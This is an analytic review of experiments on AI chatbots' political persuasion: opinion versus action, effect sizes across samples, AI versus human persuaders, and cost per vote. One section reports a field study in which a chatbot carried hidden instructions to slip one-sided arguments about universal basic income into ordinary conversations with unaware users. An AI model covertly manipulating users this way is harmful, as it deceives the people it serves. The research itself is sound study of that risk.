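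The conversations also affected what people did with money. In the first experiment, participants gave the organization an extra 4.9% of their bonus, or about 8 pence. They were 11.3 percentage points more likely to keep the money they had raised for charity assigned to that organization instead of switching it to another. They also clicked 2.3 more times in a tedious task that raised money for it, but this effect was no longer significant without the petition on child poverty. In the second experiment, people were 6.1 percentage points more likely to direct a 25-pence donation to the organization.

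A persuaded person will not necessarily donate money. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) compared talking to a Google chatbot with reading one-sided information cards. On public policy, the chatbot made people more willing to sign a petition but had no detectable effect on donations. The petition always matched the person's final opinion, so a signature could count as a success for the chatbot only if the person ended up agreeing with the position it argued for. This design tied signing to opinion more closely than the UK experiments did.

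In the experiment that compared AI with professional fundraisers, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested whether an effect on giving lasts. They offered 2,888 people the chance to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. When the researchers gave people another £1 about four and a half months later, they could not detect either effect. A short-lived effect can still help a campaign that asks for a signature or a donation during the conversation, because that signature or donation still counts after the effect fades. A campaign that asks for a vote next month needs the effect to last until then.

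### When the best message for opinion is the worst for action

In the petition experiments, conversations increased both support for the petition and signing on average, but those that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the first experiment, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues compared 15 conditions, pairing each of five AI models with three kinds of conversation. The correlation between a condition's effect on support and its effect on signing was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18.

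Giving people facts about the issue was among the best of those eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, while a strategy that let the model combine all the others raised it by 23.7. Asking people to plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points.

The first experiment had fifteen conditions and the second had eight, which are very few for estimating a correlation. A standard approximation that treats the conditions as independent gives 95% confidence intervals of −0.47 to 0.55 for the first experiment and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. The true relationship could therefore be moderately positive in the first experiment and even strongly positive in the second. Noise in each condition's estimated effects would also pull the correlations towards zero.

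Other results make a strong relationship between effects on opinion and effects on signing less likely, at least in the first experiment. Across the same 15 conditions, how much people said they had learned had a correlation of 0.87 with the effect on opinion and −0.15 with the effect on signing. Fifteen conditions were therefore enough to reveal a very strong relationship, but learning had one only with opinion. O'Keefe's review, however, found closer agreement between attitudes and behaviour. A campaign that wants action should therefore test its messages on action where it can, instead of assuming that either pattern applies.

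### Different outcomes need different weights

Effects on opinion were also concentrated among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while effects on behaviour were concentrated among those who had (people who rated their agreement above 5 out of 7). The researchers checked that the pattern did not arise because supporters had little room to move up the scale, but the analysis was exploratory.

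This pattern is plausible. People who already agree have little reason to change their minds, but may not have signed yet. Opponents may soften their views and still not want their names on a petition. Advocacy groups often try to get sympathizers to act, so a survey that measures only opinion could miss most of their success.

This complicates transport, because a sample with too many supporters can overestimate the effect on opinion and underestimate the effect on behaviour, or the reverse. In a hypothetical example, supporters make up 60% of the sample but 30% of the electorate.

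| Outcome | Effect on supporters | Effect on others | Sample effect | Population effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion (0 to 100) | 1 point | 5 points | 2.6 points | 3.8 points |
| Signing a petition | 20 pp | 4 pp | 13.6 pp | 8.8 pp |

The sample understates the effect on opinion by about a third and overstates the effect on signing by more than half. No single correction factor can fix both errors. Weighting by prior support would fix them, but researchers would need to know how common that support is in the electorate, which a census does not measure.

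The assumption of no missing moderators must also hold separately for each outcome. Age and party might explain most of the variation in a message's effect on opinions, while its effect on signing might depend on whether people have ever campaigned for anything. So evidence that weighting works for opinions is not enough to justify using the same weights for behaviour.

### From scale points to switched sides

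Even if opinion is the right outcome, a forecaster has to convert a change in scale points into a number of people who changed sides. Suppose ten voters rate a candidate from 0 to 100 and vote for the candidate if their rating is above 50. Each message below raises the average rating from 50 to 54.

| Situation | Ratings of the ten voters | Number above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 10, 20, 30, 40, 48, 52, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 5 |
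| Message moves everyone by 4 | 14, 24, 34, 44, 52, 56, 64, 74, 84, 94 | 6 |
| Message moves four supporters by 10 each | 10, 20, 30, 40, 48, 62, 70, 80, 90, 90 | 5 |
| Message wins over three opponents | 10, 20, 52, 54, 52, 52, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 8 |

The same 4-point average can mean no new supporters, one or three. If everyone moves by the same small amount, a rough rule is

share who switch = shift in points × share of voters per point just below the line

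If 1% of voters are at each point just below 50, a 4-point shift would switch 4% of all voters. In a polarized electorate with only 0.2% at each point, it would switch 0.8%.

In the video experiment on technology companies, for example, the MSNBC clip raised the average number of companies that people wanted to break up by 0.49, but the share who wanted to break up at least one was 76%, compared with 77% in the control group. The Fox clip had a smaller effect on the average, lowering it by 0.31, but a much larger effect on the share, which fell to 64%.

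Coppock and colleagues faced this problem when they estimated what it costs to change a mind with an op-ed. They had measured opinions only on scales, so they had to choose a cutoff score above which a reader counted as agreeing with the author, and they had not chosen one in advance. On MTurk, the op-eds raised agreement by 13 percentage points if the cutoff was low enough for 75% of the control group to agree already, by 20 points if half did, and by 21 points if a quarter did. For the flat-tax op-ed, the figures were 8, 20 and 18 points.

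The op-ed researchers estimate that changing one mind costs about 50 cents to $3. That estimate uses the immediate effects. If half the change disappears within 10 days, a lasting change costs roughly twice as much. They also point out that only about 0.2% of American adults read even a very successful op-ed. If 10% of those readers change their minds, national opinion moves by 0.02 percentage points.

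Recording which side people are on before and after the message is safer. Akbulut and colleagues counted people who crossed the midpoint separately from those who became surer of what they already thought. In the experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, 48% of people who began as opponents became supporters after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. Some people near the middle will cross without being persuaded, so the 48% overstates how many the AI persuaded, but this does not inflate the difference between the AI and the humans.

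### From switched sides to votes

A person who changes sides affects an election only if they vote. Suppose a message persuades 30 of 1,000 adults to switch from candidate B to candidate A but doesn't change whether they vote. A's margin over B improves by 60 votes if all of them vote, by 48 if 80% do, and by 18 if only 30% do.

Another message might change nobody's preference but raise turnout among A's 400 supporters from 60% to 66%. That would add 24 votes to A's margin, more than the persuasive message would add if only 30% of the people it persuades vote. A survey that asked only which candidate people preferred would show no effect. A message can also bring out the other candidate's supporters, so a forecast should account for its effect on preference and its effect on turnout among both candidates' supporters.

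The petition experiments show that a short conversation can get people to act, but voting usually takes more effort than filling in an online form, and it happens later. In many countries, researchers can check official records to see whether participants voted, but because ballots are secret, they can learn whom people voted for only by asking them or by comparing totals for whole precincts.

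## AI persuasion measured in survey experiments

Researchers usually measure AI's persuasive power by paying people on an online panel to chat with a language model about politics, then asking for their opinions. The largest such study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues, 2025) studied candidate choice in three national elections and includes the Trump and Harris experiment described earlier. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with campaign advertisements, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders.

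| Study | Participants | Comparison | Main estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion* | 76,977 UK adults | No persuasive conversation | 8.6 to 11.8 points out of 100 for four leading models |
| Lin and colleagues, US | 2,306 Americans | Own earlier answers, or a chatbot for the rival candidate | About 3 points out of 100; about 2 pp in vote choice |
| Lin and colleagues, Canada and Poland | Adults in each country | Own earlier answers, or a chatbot for the rival candidate | About 10 pp in vote choice among people who did not already support the candidate |
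| Chen and colleagues, August 2025 | 12,988 people, on US policies | Unrelated video or blank page | 20.3 pp on immigration; 13.6 pp on the minimum wage |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | 4,055 people, on UK policies | Chat with an AI about a neutral subject | About 13 points out of 100 |

Most of the participants came from Prolific. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, people earned a fixed fee for completing two exchanges with the model, but they stayed for an average of seven exchanges and nine minutes. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues paid about £12 an hour, let people return for further sessions on other issues, and excluded anyone who failed a screening test for engagement. Conversations in that study lasted a median of 14 minutes. The estimates therefore apply to people who are willing to discuss politics at some length with a stranger or a machine for pay.

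### Units and comparison groups

The results are more alike than the table suggests. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* and the comparison with human persuaders both report changes in average agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, which they call "percentage points". Chen and colleagues measured agreement on a five-point scale, then counted how many people took the chatbot's side.

On the original five-point scale, their chatbots moved opinion by 0.57 points on immigration and 0.52 on the minimum wage. On a 0–100 scale, these shifts are 14.2 and 13.0 points, close to the 13 points in the last row. Although average opinion moved by nearly the same amount on both issues, the share of supporters rose by 20.3 percentage points on immigration and 13.6 on the minimum wage, presumably because more people were near the line between supporters and everyone else on immigration.

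What each number measures also depends on the comparison group. The neutral chats in the last row remove any effect of just talking to an AI, but the US election experiment had no neutral chats. The journal's review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, gives two estimates for the pro-Harris chatbot. The share of people intending to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 pp from their earlier answers, and by 3.1 pp relative to people who had talked to the pro-Trump chatbot. The second figure roughly adds the support Harris gained from one chatbot to the support she lost from the other, so it would overstate the effect of either chatbot alone.

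Nature Asia (2025) reports that participants in that research knew the AI would try to persuade them, but according to the methods text in the review file, the researchers told them that the AI was neutral and that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact. A campaign that openly ran its own chatbot could not plausibly call it neutral, and *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* suggests that this would make the chatbot somewhat less persuasive.

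### AI against advertisements and expert humans

On immigration, Chen and colleagues randomly assigned some people to watch a 43-second video arguing for in-state tuition for undocumented students. The video increased support by 13.5 pp, so the chatbots were about 50% more effective at winning supporters. On the five-point scale, they were 37% more effective. Both figures compare one video with one conversation, which could last more than eight minutes and in which the chatbots wrote a median of 614 words.

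Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave human persuaders a better chance by offering most groups prizes of up to £1,000 and paying elite debaters, including four world champions, to research the issues in advance. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points out of 100) | AI's advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary Prolific workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
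| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row's advantage comes from a separate analysis of the coaching experiment, in which the AI's estimated effect was slightly larger.

The AI's lead depended on how much it could write. It normally answered in under a second, with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The 4-point advantage is therefore evidence about text conversations in which people are willing to read long replies. It may not apply to phone calls or to people who skim their messages.

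### A uniform advantage can hide uneven effects

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested whether any of 14 participant traits changed the size of AI's advantage over humans. Two did after correction for multiple testing. The advantage was 8.7 points among people whose initial agreement was at the 25th percentile and 3.7 points at the 75th, perhaps because people who already agreed had less room to move. It was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

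It would be easy to conclude that the other 12 traits do not matter for transport. But the tests concern the difference between two effects:

AI's advantage in a group = AI's effect in the group − humans' effect in the group

A trait that changes both effects by the same amount does not change the difference between them. For example, if younger people were easier to persuade by the same amount no matter who was persuading them, age would not affect the difference.

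| Age | AI's effect | Humans' effect | AI's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| 50 and over | 8 | 2 | 6 |

Suppose an AI moved people under 50 by 16 points and older people by 8, but its advantage over human persuaders was the same in both groups. Age would not moderate the advantage, but it would change the AI's total effect. If 80% of the sample and 50% of the electorate were under 50, the AI's effect would be 14.4 points in the sample and 12 in the electorate. The sample would give the right advantage but overstate the total effect by 20%. Conversely, if an AI moved everyone by 12 points but humans did better with well-informed people, knowledge would moderate the advantage but not the AI's own effect.

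The AI's advantage over humans may differ between subgroups. The AI did significantly better in 45 of the 49 subgroups, and its estimated lead ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points, though some of that range is noise.

Prior attitude is the moderator most likely to matter. As a rough illustration, suppose half the participants initially disagree with the policy and half agree, and AI's advantage is 8.7 points among those who disagree and 3.7 among those who agree. The average advantage is then 6.2 points. If 70% of the electorate initially disagreed, the average would be 0.7 × 8.7 + 0.3 × 3.7 = 7.2 points. A forecaster would need to know how the electorate felt about each issue beforehand.

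### Differences in the total effect

Lin and colleagues used an algorithm called a causal forest to search for groups in which the chatbots' total effect was unusually large or small. In their replies to the referees, they report no evidence that gender, education or race mattered. There was some evidence of smaller effects on older people. Across their experiments, effects were smaller among people more involved in politics and larger among people who trusted AI. These analyses were exploratory, but age, political involvement and trust in AI all plausibly affect who signs up to chat with an AI.

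Age and trust would probably make the sample effect too large, because online panels tend to be young and people who distrust AI may avoid such studies. Political involvement could make it too small if people who enjoy politics are more likely to volunteer. Without comparable figures for the electorate, nobody can say how much these biases offset one another.

The chatbots also had larger effects on people who initially opposed their candidate, partly because most of the candidate's existing supporters were already at or very near the end of the scale.

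In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, chatbots moved people towards a policy much more than away from it. The experiment ran in November 2025 with 6,157 people from Prolific, and each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. People who began opposed to a policy moved towards it by 17 to 26 percentage points, depending on the model, while people who began in favour moved away from it by 8 to 12 percentage points.

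Both policies were liberal, so the chatbots may be better at making liberal arguments, or conservatives may be easier to persuade. The researchers also suggest that conservatives who join Prolific may be unusual, or that the result is specific to these two policies. If unusual conservatives are the cause, weighting the sample by party would make the problem worse by counting those conservatives more heavily.

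This experiment is also a poor basis for forecasting effects on all voters, because it excluded conversations in which the chatbot and the person already agreed. A campaign that could not target its opponents would have many such conversations and could win few new supporters from them.

### Reweighting from one Prolific sample to another

Adjusting for who took part cut one of Chen and colleagues' estimates by 39%. A technical fault had replaced their advertisement against a higher minimum wage with a blank page, so they used an estimate from their 2025 study, in which a similar advertisement had moved 9.7% of a Prolific sample to oppose the increase. Weighting that sample to resemble their new one on ten traits and attitudes reduced the estimate to 5.9%.

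Both samples came from the same platform and had answered almost identical surveys. The newer participants were on average about a year younger, and 62% were women, compared with 57% of the earlier sample. They were also more favourable to in-state tuition for undocumented students (2.80 versus 2.60 on a five-point scale). If these seemingly small differences changed the effect by 39%, the gap between Prolific and an electorate could change it by much more.

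Weighting normally makes an estimate noisier, but here the standard error halved, from 1.6 to 0.8 pp. The original and weighted estimates came from different statistical procedures, so the change of method may explain part of the drop.

The adjustment also changes how the chatbots compare with the advertisement. Their 13.6 pp effect is 40% larger than the original estimate for the advertisement and 130% larger than the adjusted one. The immigration comparison avoids this ambiguity because the researchers randomly assigned people from one sample to the advertisement or a chatbot.

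### A referee's objection to the election experiments

A referee of Lin and colleagues' paper objected that people who choose to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to new arguments, especially if they have joined a survey panel and expect to complete a task. The referee also asked how well the participants represented American voters.

The researchers largely agreed with the first point. They added a passage to the article acknowledging that people who join panels and opt into AI studies may show larger effects than people who do not, and that a campaign would struggle to get its opponents to talk to a chatbot. The concession is fair, but the size of the bias remains unknown. There are no data on people who would never take part, so even a perfect causal forest could not estimate the effect on them. Researchers could partly measure the bias by offering some people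 much higher pay and checking whether the extra recruits are persuaded less.

Of the 2,457 Americans who answered the initial questions, 2,306 finished, and the researchers found no sign that dropout differed between the two chatbots. This is good evidence that the comparison between the chatbots is sound, but it does not make the people who finished any more typical of voters.

The reply about representativeness is weaker. Lin and colleagues published more statistics describing their participants, including average political interest (61 out of 100) and trust in AI (54 out of 100). The American sample was 46% Democrats, 38% Republicans and 16% independents. But these statistics alone do not show how much the sample differs from the electorate, and the reply did not include an estimate weighted to match voters.

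The researchers also defended their choice of platforms, Prolific and CloudResearch's Connect, by citing the nine-platform comparison by Stagnaro and colleagues. That comparison supports using these platforms to get careful answers. But in its "welfare" experiment, the less representative samples missed real differences between groups, which is a reason to worry about subgroup effects estimated on convenience samples.

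Their strongest argument was that they had repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Chatbots again moved people towards the candidates they argued for, which is good evidence that the direction of the effect generalizes. The size of the effect did not generalize, since American vote choice moved by about 2 percentage points, with no significant difference between Harris and Trump supporters, while vote choice in Canada and Poland moved by about 10 points among people who had not already supported the candidate.

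The participants' measured traits do not explain this gap. Canadians in the study trusted AI less than the Americans did (42 versus 54 out of 100), which should have made the effect smaller in Canada. Average political interest was similar in all three countries, between 59 and 64. Weighting the American sample by these traits could not have predicted the Canadian result.

Lin and colleagues suggest several other explanations in the review file. Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump, and they were choosing between two main parties instead of several. The American chatbots were also meant to discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting, which may have made their message less clear. These are differences in setting or treatment, so a better sample of Americans would not have removed them. The researchers also warn against generalizing from US presidential politics.

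In the smallest American experiment, with 501 people, chatbots also moved support for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics, by roughly 10 to 23 points out of 100 depending on how people felt beforehand. The upper end of that range is uncertain because some of the groups were small, including 99 strong opponents. Field experiments on campaign contact similarly found larger effects on ballot measures than in general elections.

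### What the meta-analyses add

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons between language models and human persuaders from seven studies, with 17,422 participants. On average, the models were more persuasive by 0.02 SD, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But about 76% of the variation between the estimates reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to how persuasive any particular chatbot will be.

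Together, the AI model, the subject and the format (a single message or a conversation) accounted for 82% of the real variation among the estimates. That figure deserves little weight, because a statistical model with several predictors can fit 12 estimates well by chance, and none of the three predictors was significant on its own. Nine of the 12 estimates came from Prolific, two from MTurk and one from Lucid, so the choice of platform is unlikely to be the main source of disagreement. Nearly half the participants came from the 2025 chatbot study by Chen, Kalla and colleagues.

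Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025, and some of their estimates concern GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* reports that an older meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, covering 121 experiments, also found no difference between AI and humans in changing attitudes. The larger AI advantages in the newer experiments do not contradict these averages, because the newer experiments tested better models in longer conversations. They show that an average over past models goes out of date quickly. The newest experiments described here finished collecting data in May 2026, and AI companies have released more capable models since then.

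### Which results carry over

The relative persuasiveness of two persuaders should generally transport better than the size of either one's effect. If effects among ordinary voters were only 30% as large as those measured on a paid panel, the AI's 12.9 points would become 3.9 and the elite debaters' 8.3 would become 2.5. The AI would still be about 55% more persuasive, although its lead would shrink from 4.6 points to 1.4. The ratio stays the same only if both effects shrink by the same proportion, which would not happen if, for example, voters listened to a human canvasser but closed the window when a chatbot appeared.

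Several comparisons have given similar results across people and issues. In both experiments by Chen and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive overall and xAI's Grok was the least, with models from OpenAI and Google between them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, a conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model in one test and 52% more in another. Personalizing the arguments added only 0.4 points to a baseline effect of 8.5, and in Poland, removing personalization made no significant difference.

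Most of the persuasive effect in these experiments faded over time. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted people again after a median of ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, leaving AI ahead by 1.5 points. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. In the US election experiment, about a third of the effect remained after an average of 41 days.

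Comparisons are less dependable when the model changes. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* found that telling models to focus on facts and evidence increased their effect by 2.3 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive. Chen and colleagues later used the same facts-and-evidence instruction and found no overall benefit. It seemed to help Claude slightly, but it cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points.

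A ranking can also change when a different outcome is measured. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, the conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures.

These results can help someone decide which chatbot to worry about, or whether chatbots deserve more attention than leaflets. Forecasting votes requires the absolute size of the effect, which varied several-fold between countries even when the same team ran similar experiments. It also requires knowing how many voters would talk to a political chatbot without being paid. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* names voters' willingness to do so as a likely limit on AI's influence, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*.

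## AI persuasion in ordinary use and across an electorate

Two studies have tried to measure how often AI persuasion would reach voters outside a survey. Velez and colleagues gave registered voters a chatbot for everyday use and hid political persuasion in it. Chen and colleagues advertised a political chatbot online and counted how many people talked to it.

### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

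In the summer of 2026, Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, inviting them to try a new chatbot service. It offered web search, voice chat and a daily news digest, and ran on two commercial models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. After participants had spent about four weeks getting used to it, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups:

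- For 1,422 people, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.
- Another 1,106 people used the same chatbot without the instruction.
- The other 632 also used it without the instruction for eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI during the final survey.

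The hidden instruction allowed one or two sentences of argument, at most once per conversation. Someone asking about automation and jobs, for example, might read that UBI was one idea being discussed, and then a reason to favour or oppose it. Participants chose their own subjects and earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. The researchers picked UBI because few Americans have firm views on it and because it is relevant to everyday questions about work and money.

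After eight weeks, covert persuasion had moved opinion by 0.034 SD (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.07), compared with 0.36 SD for the single overt conversation. On the yes-or-no version of a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, the covert effect was 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) and the overt effect was 21 points (16.9 to 24.9). The covert and overt estimates come from the same pool of participants and the same questions, so an unusual sample cannot explain the difference.

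### Few openings and weak arguments

Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to see UBI mentioned, but after five weeks only a third had. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen at least one mention of UBI. The chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

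Some of those mentions did not clearly argue for the intended side. Among people who answered the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who had read such an argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by this share estimates the effect on the people the arguments reached:

0.034 / 0.51 = 0.067 SD

The researchers' own figure, from unrounded numbers, is 0.068 SD (0.00 to 0.14), assuming that the instruction changed opinions only through conversations that argued the intended side. If the vaguer mentions also changed opinions, 0.068 is too high.

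If the people reached had moved as far as those in the overt conversation, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 SD, about five times the actual effect. The tenfold difference between overt and covert persuasion therefore combines a factor of about two from limited exposure and a factor of about five from the weaker effect on people exposed.

The covert effect may have been weaker for several reasons. The sentences that named UBI came to a median of 54 words per covert conversation and 212 per overt one. People also read the covert arguments while they were busy with another question. The researchers measured the overt effect immediately, whereas some covert arguments were weeks old by the final survey. Among the 24% of respondents whose conversations had offered an opening for UBI in the previous 24 hours, the effect on those reached was 0.14 SD, about twice the overall figure.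 This suggests that people forgot the arguments or that the effect wore off, but these respondents were not a random subset.

The third of participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for persuasion went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest openings, but they showed no larger change in opinion. This is only weak evidence that additional persuasive conversations don't increase the effect, because the confidence interval for the change in effect per standard deviation of predicted openings runs from −0.045 to 0.038 SD, which includes increases larger than the entire average effect.

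Covert instructions can work better when people are already discussing the subject. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to talk to the chatbot about social media. Some got a version with hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, and the rest got a balanced version. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 SD relative to the balanced one, several times the covert effect on UBI.

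### Limits in both directions

Covert persuasion probably looked stronger in the experiment than it would be in ordinary use, because participants were paid to keep talking, the researchers added features that created more openings for persuasion, and UBI has no fixed party label. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on polarizing issues and in prominent elections.

Other features of the experiment may have made the effect look weaker. The chatbot's instruction was deliberately restrained, and a company could also train a model to be more persuasive or give it biased sources. Participants had used the chatbot for only about a month, whereas a company could keep trying to persuade people for years. Participants also knew they were in a study that might show them persuasive information. The researchers cancelled a follow-up survey because the initial effect was so small, so the experiment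 does not show how long the effect lasts.

The chatbot also argued against each person's own view, whereas a company promoting UBI would argue for it with everyone, including people who already support it. In the experiment, covert persuasion moved opponents 0.057 SD towards UBI and supporters 0.022 SD away from it. A third of the participants were opponents, so their movement alone would raise average support across the group by about 0.02 SD, plus whatever the same arguments added among supporters and people with no clear view.

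Fewer than one in a thousand of the registered voters invited enrolled. Voter records show how the 3,160 differed from all registered voters in the three states:

| Trait | All registered voters | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 51.3 | 47.3 |
| Registered Democrats | 39.3% | 51.5% |
| Registered Republicans | 31.3% | 16.4% |
| Voted in 2024 | 72.2% | 83.1% |
| Voted in 2022 | 48.2% | 61.0% |

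This mix could matter for the overt effect, which was 0.42 SD among people who initially supported UBI and 0.22 SD among those who opposed it. In an electorate split evenly between the two, the average would be 0.32 SD instead of 0.36. This modest correction assumes that supporters who volunteered respond like supporters who ignored the email.

### The same topic on Prolific

Before launching the service, Velez and colleagues tested its two models on 1,000 people from Prolific. Each person either had one conversation with a chatbot that argued against their view of UBI or talked about something unrelated. DeepSeek moved opinion by 0.56 SD and Claude by 0.82 SD. The overt conversation with registered voters moved opinion by 0.36 SD, which is 64% of DeepSeek's effect and 44% of Claude's.

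This looks like direct evidence that Prolific samples exaggerate AI persuasion, but several other differences could contribute to the gap.

Chance could explain much of the 0.20 SD gap with DeepSeek (confidence interval about 0.00 to 0.40), but the 0.46 SD gap with Claude (0.24 to 0.67) is too large to attribute to chance.

The size of the gap that needs explaining therefore depends heavily on the model. If the final survey's chatbot ran on DeepSeek, the service's default, only the smaller gap needs explaining.

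*The questions and the scale* may also differ. The appendix describes the Prolific test in a few sentences, without listing its questions or explaining how the researchers standardized the answers. In the field experiment, they standardized three answers separately and then averaged them. The average varies less than the individual answers, so dividing the effect by the average's standard deviation would give a larger number. If the answers correlated at 0.7 (an assumed figure), the effect would rise from 0.36 to 0.40.

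A narrower spread of opinion on Prolific would also inflate the effect there, but the spread would have to be much narrower. The overt conversation shifted opinion by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, which equals 0.36 SD because one SD is about 1.4 points. The same shift would equal 0.56 SD only if one SD were under 0.9 points.

*Prior opinions* alone cannot account for the whole gap. Supporters of UBI moved most in the field experiment, but even if everyone on Prolific had started as a supporter, the expected effect would be 0.42 SD.

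Repeated questions may have made the registered voters harder to persuade. They had answered a question about UBI in successive weekly surveys, and answered all three questions again just before the overt conversation. People who have just stated an opinion several times may be reluctant to contradict themselves.

Even after these allowances, the sample could plausibly explain part of the gap. Prolific participants may read more carefully, or be more willing to change an answer when someone gives them a reason. Researchers could isolate the effect of the sample by running the final conversation on both samples with the same model, questions and dates. Until then, 44% and 64% are better treated as a warning about Prolific estimates than as correction factors.

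### What it costs to win a vote with a chatbot

In their 2025 preprint, Chen and colleagues compared the cost of persuading voters with chatbots and with video advertisements. For either method,

cost per vote = cost of reaching one person / effect on each person reached

The effect came from their first Prolific experiment. About five weeks after either a chatbot conversation or the video of a teacher, support for in-state tuition for undocumented students was still about 5 percentage points higher. So a "vote" here means one more person who supports a policy, which resembles a vote on a ballot measure more than a vote for a candidate.

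For the chatbot, they tried three ways of finding people to talk to:

| Recruitment | Cost per conversation | Cost per vote at 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid advertisement on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

The estimate of $53 per vote is based on all 102 people who typed at least one message. Of these, 73 typed at least two, and counting only them would raise the cost per vote to about $73.

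For video, campaign practitioners put the price of an unskippable YouTube advertisement at $50 per thousand views, or 5 cents each. Chen and colleagues had told their participants to watch carefully, so they asked 17 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the 5-point survey effect would remain on YouTube. The 12 who answered gave estimates from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used the lowest, reasoning that campaign effects are often tiny and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. One percent of the survey effect is 0.05 percentage points, so the estimated cost is $0.05 / 0.0005 = $100 per vote.

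The chatbot's effect was not reduced at all. The next table applies each assumption to both methods.

| Share of the survey effect that survives | Video | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | $48 to $74 |
| 60% (highest expert estimate) | $1.67 | $80 to $123 |
| 14% (median) | $7 | $341 to $526 |
| 1% (lowest) | $100 | $4,780 to $7,360 |

The published comparison uses the bottom figure for video and the top figures for the chatbot. At the experts' median, video costs about $7 a vote, far less than a chatbot whose full effect survives. Video is cheaper than every chatbot option as long as it keeps more than about 2% of its survey effect. The price of advertising matters too. At Google's own figures of $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views, video costs $5 to $16 a vote even if only 1% of its effect survives.

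Applying the same discount to both methods would probably discount chatbots too much, because someone who types a reply has clearly noticed the message, while someone waiting for a YouTube video to start may be looking elsewhere. But some discount seems necessary for the people recruited through Meta. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and concluded that Prolific participants were more persuadable or more willing to engage. If the chatbot kept 44% to 64% of its effect, as in the UBI comparison, the two Meta options would cost between $83 and $168 a vote, so they might not be cheaper than video even if video costs $100 a vote.

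The researchers acknowledge this imbalance and call the calculation a bounding exercise. Its assumptions favour chatbots, which strengthens their main conclusion that chatbots did not yet pose a much greater threat than ordinary campaigning, but makes the calculation poor evidence that chatbots are cheaper. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026), an account of the 2026 journal article, reports the same ranking and costs within a dollar of the preprint's. It gives the first experiment's sample as 5,150, compared with 5,198 in the preprint.

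Newer chatbots have had larger effects in surveys, which would lower their cost per vote. But even a chatbot three times as persuasive would cost $16 to $25 a vote with no discount, which is still more than video costs at the experts' median.

### From 8,253 people to 130 million

Low cost is of little use to a campaign if few people will talk to its chatbot. The Meta advertisement that offered $1 reached 8,253 people and produced 73 conversations in which the person typed at least two messages, a rate of 0.88%. Chen and colleagues scaled this up to 130 million people, about half of American adults:

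- 130 million × 73 / 8,253 = about 1.15 million conversations
- 1.15 million × 0.05 = about 57,000 votes

The 57,000 votes equal 0.04 percentage points when averaged over everyone who saw the advertisement. At the trial's prices, the campaign would cost about $4 million. Recruiting all of Prolific's roughly 110,000 active American users would yield only 5,500 votes.

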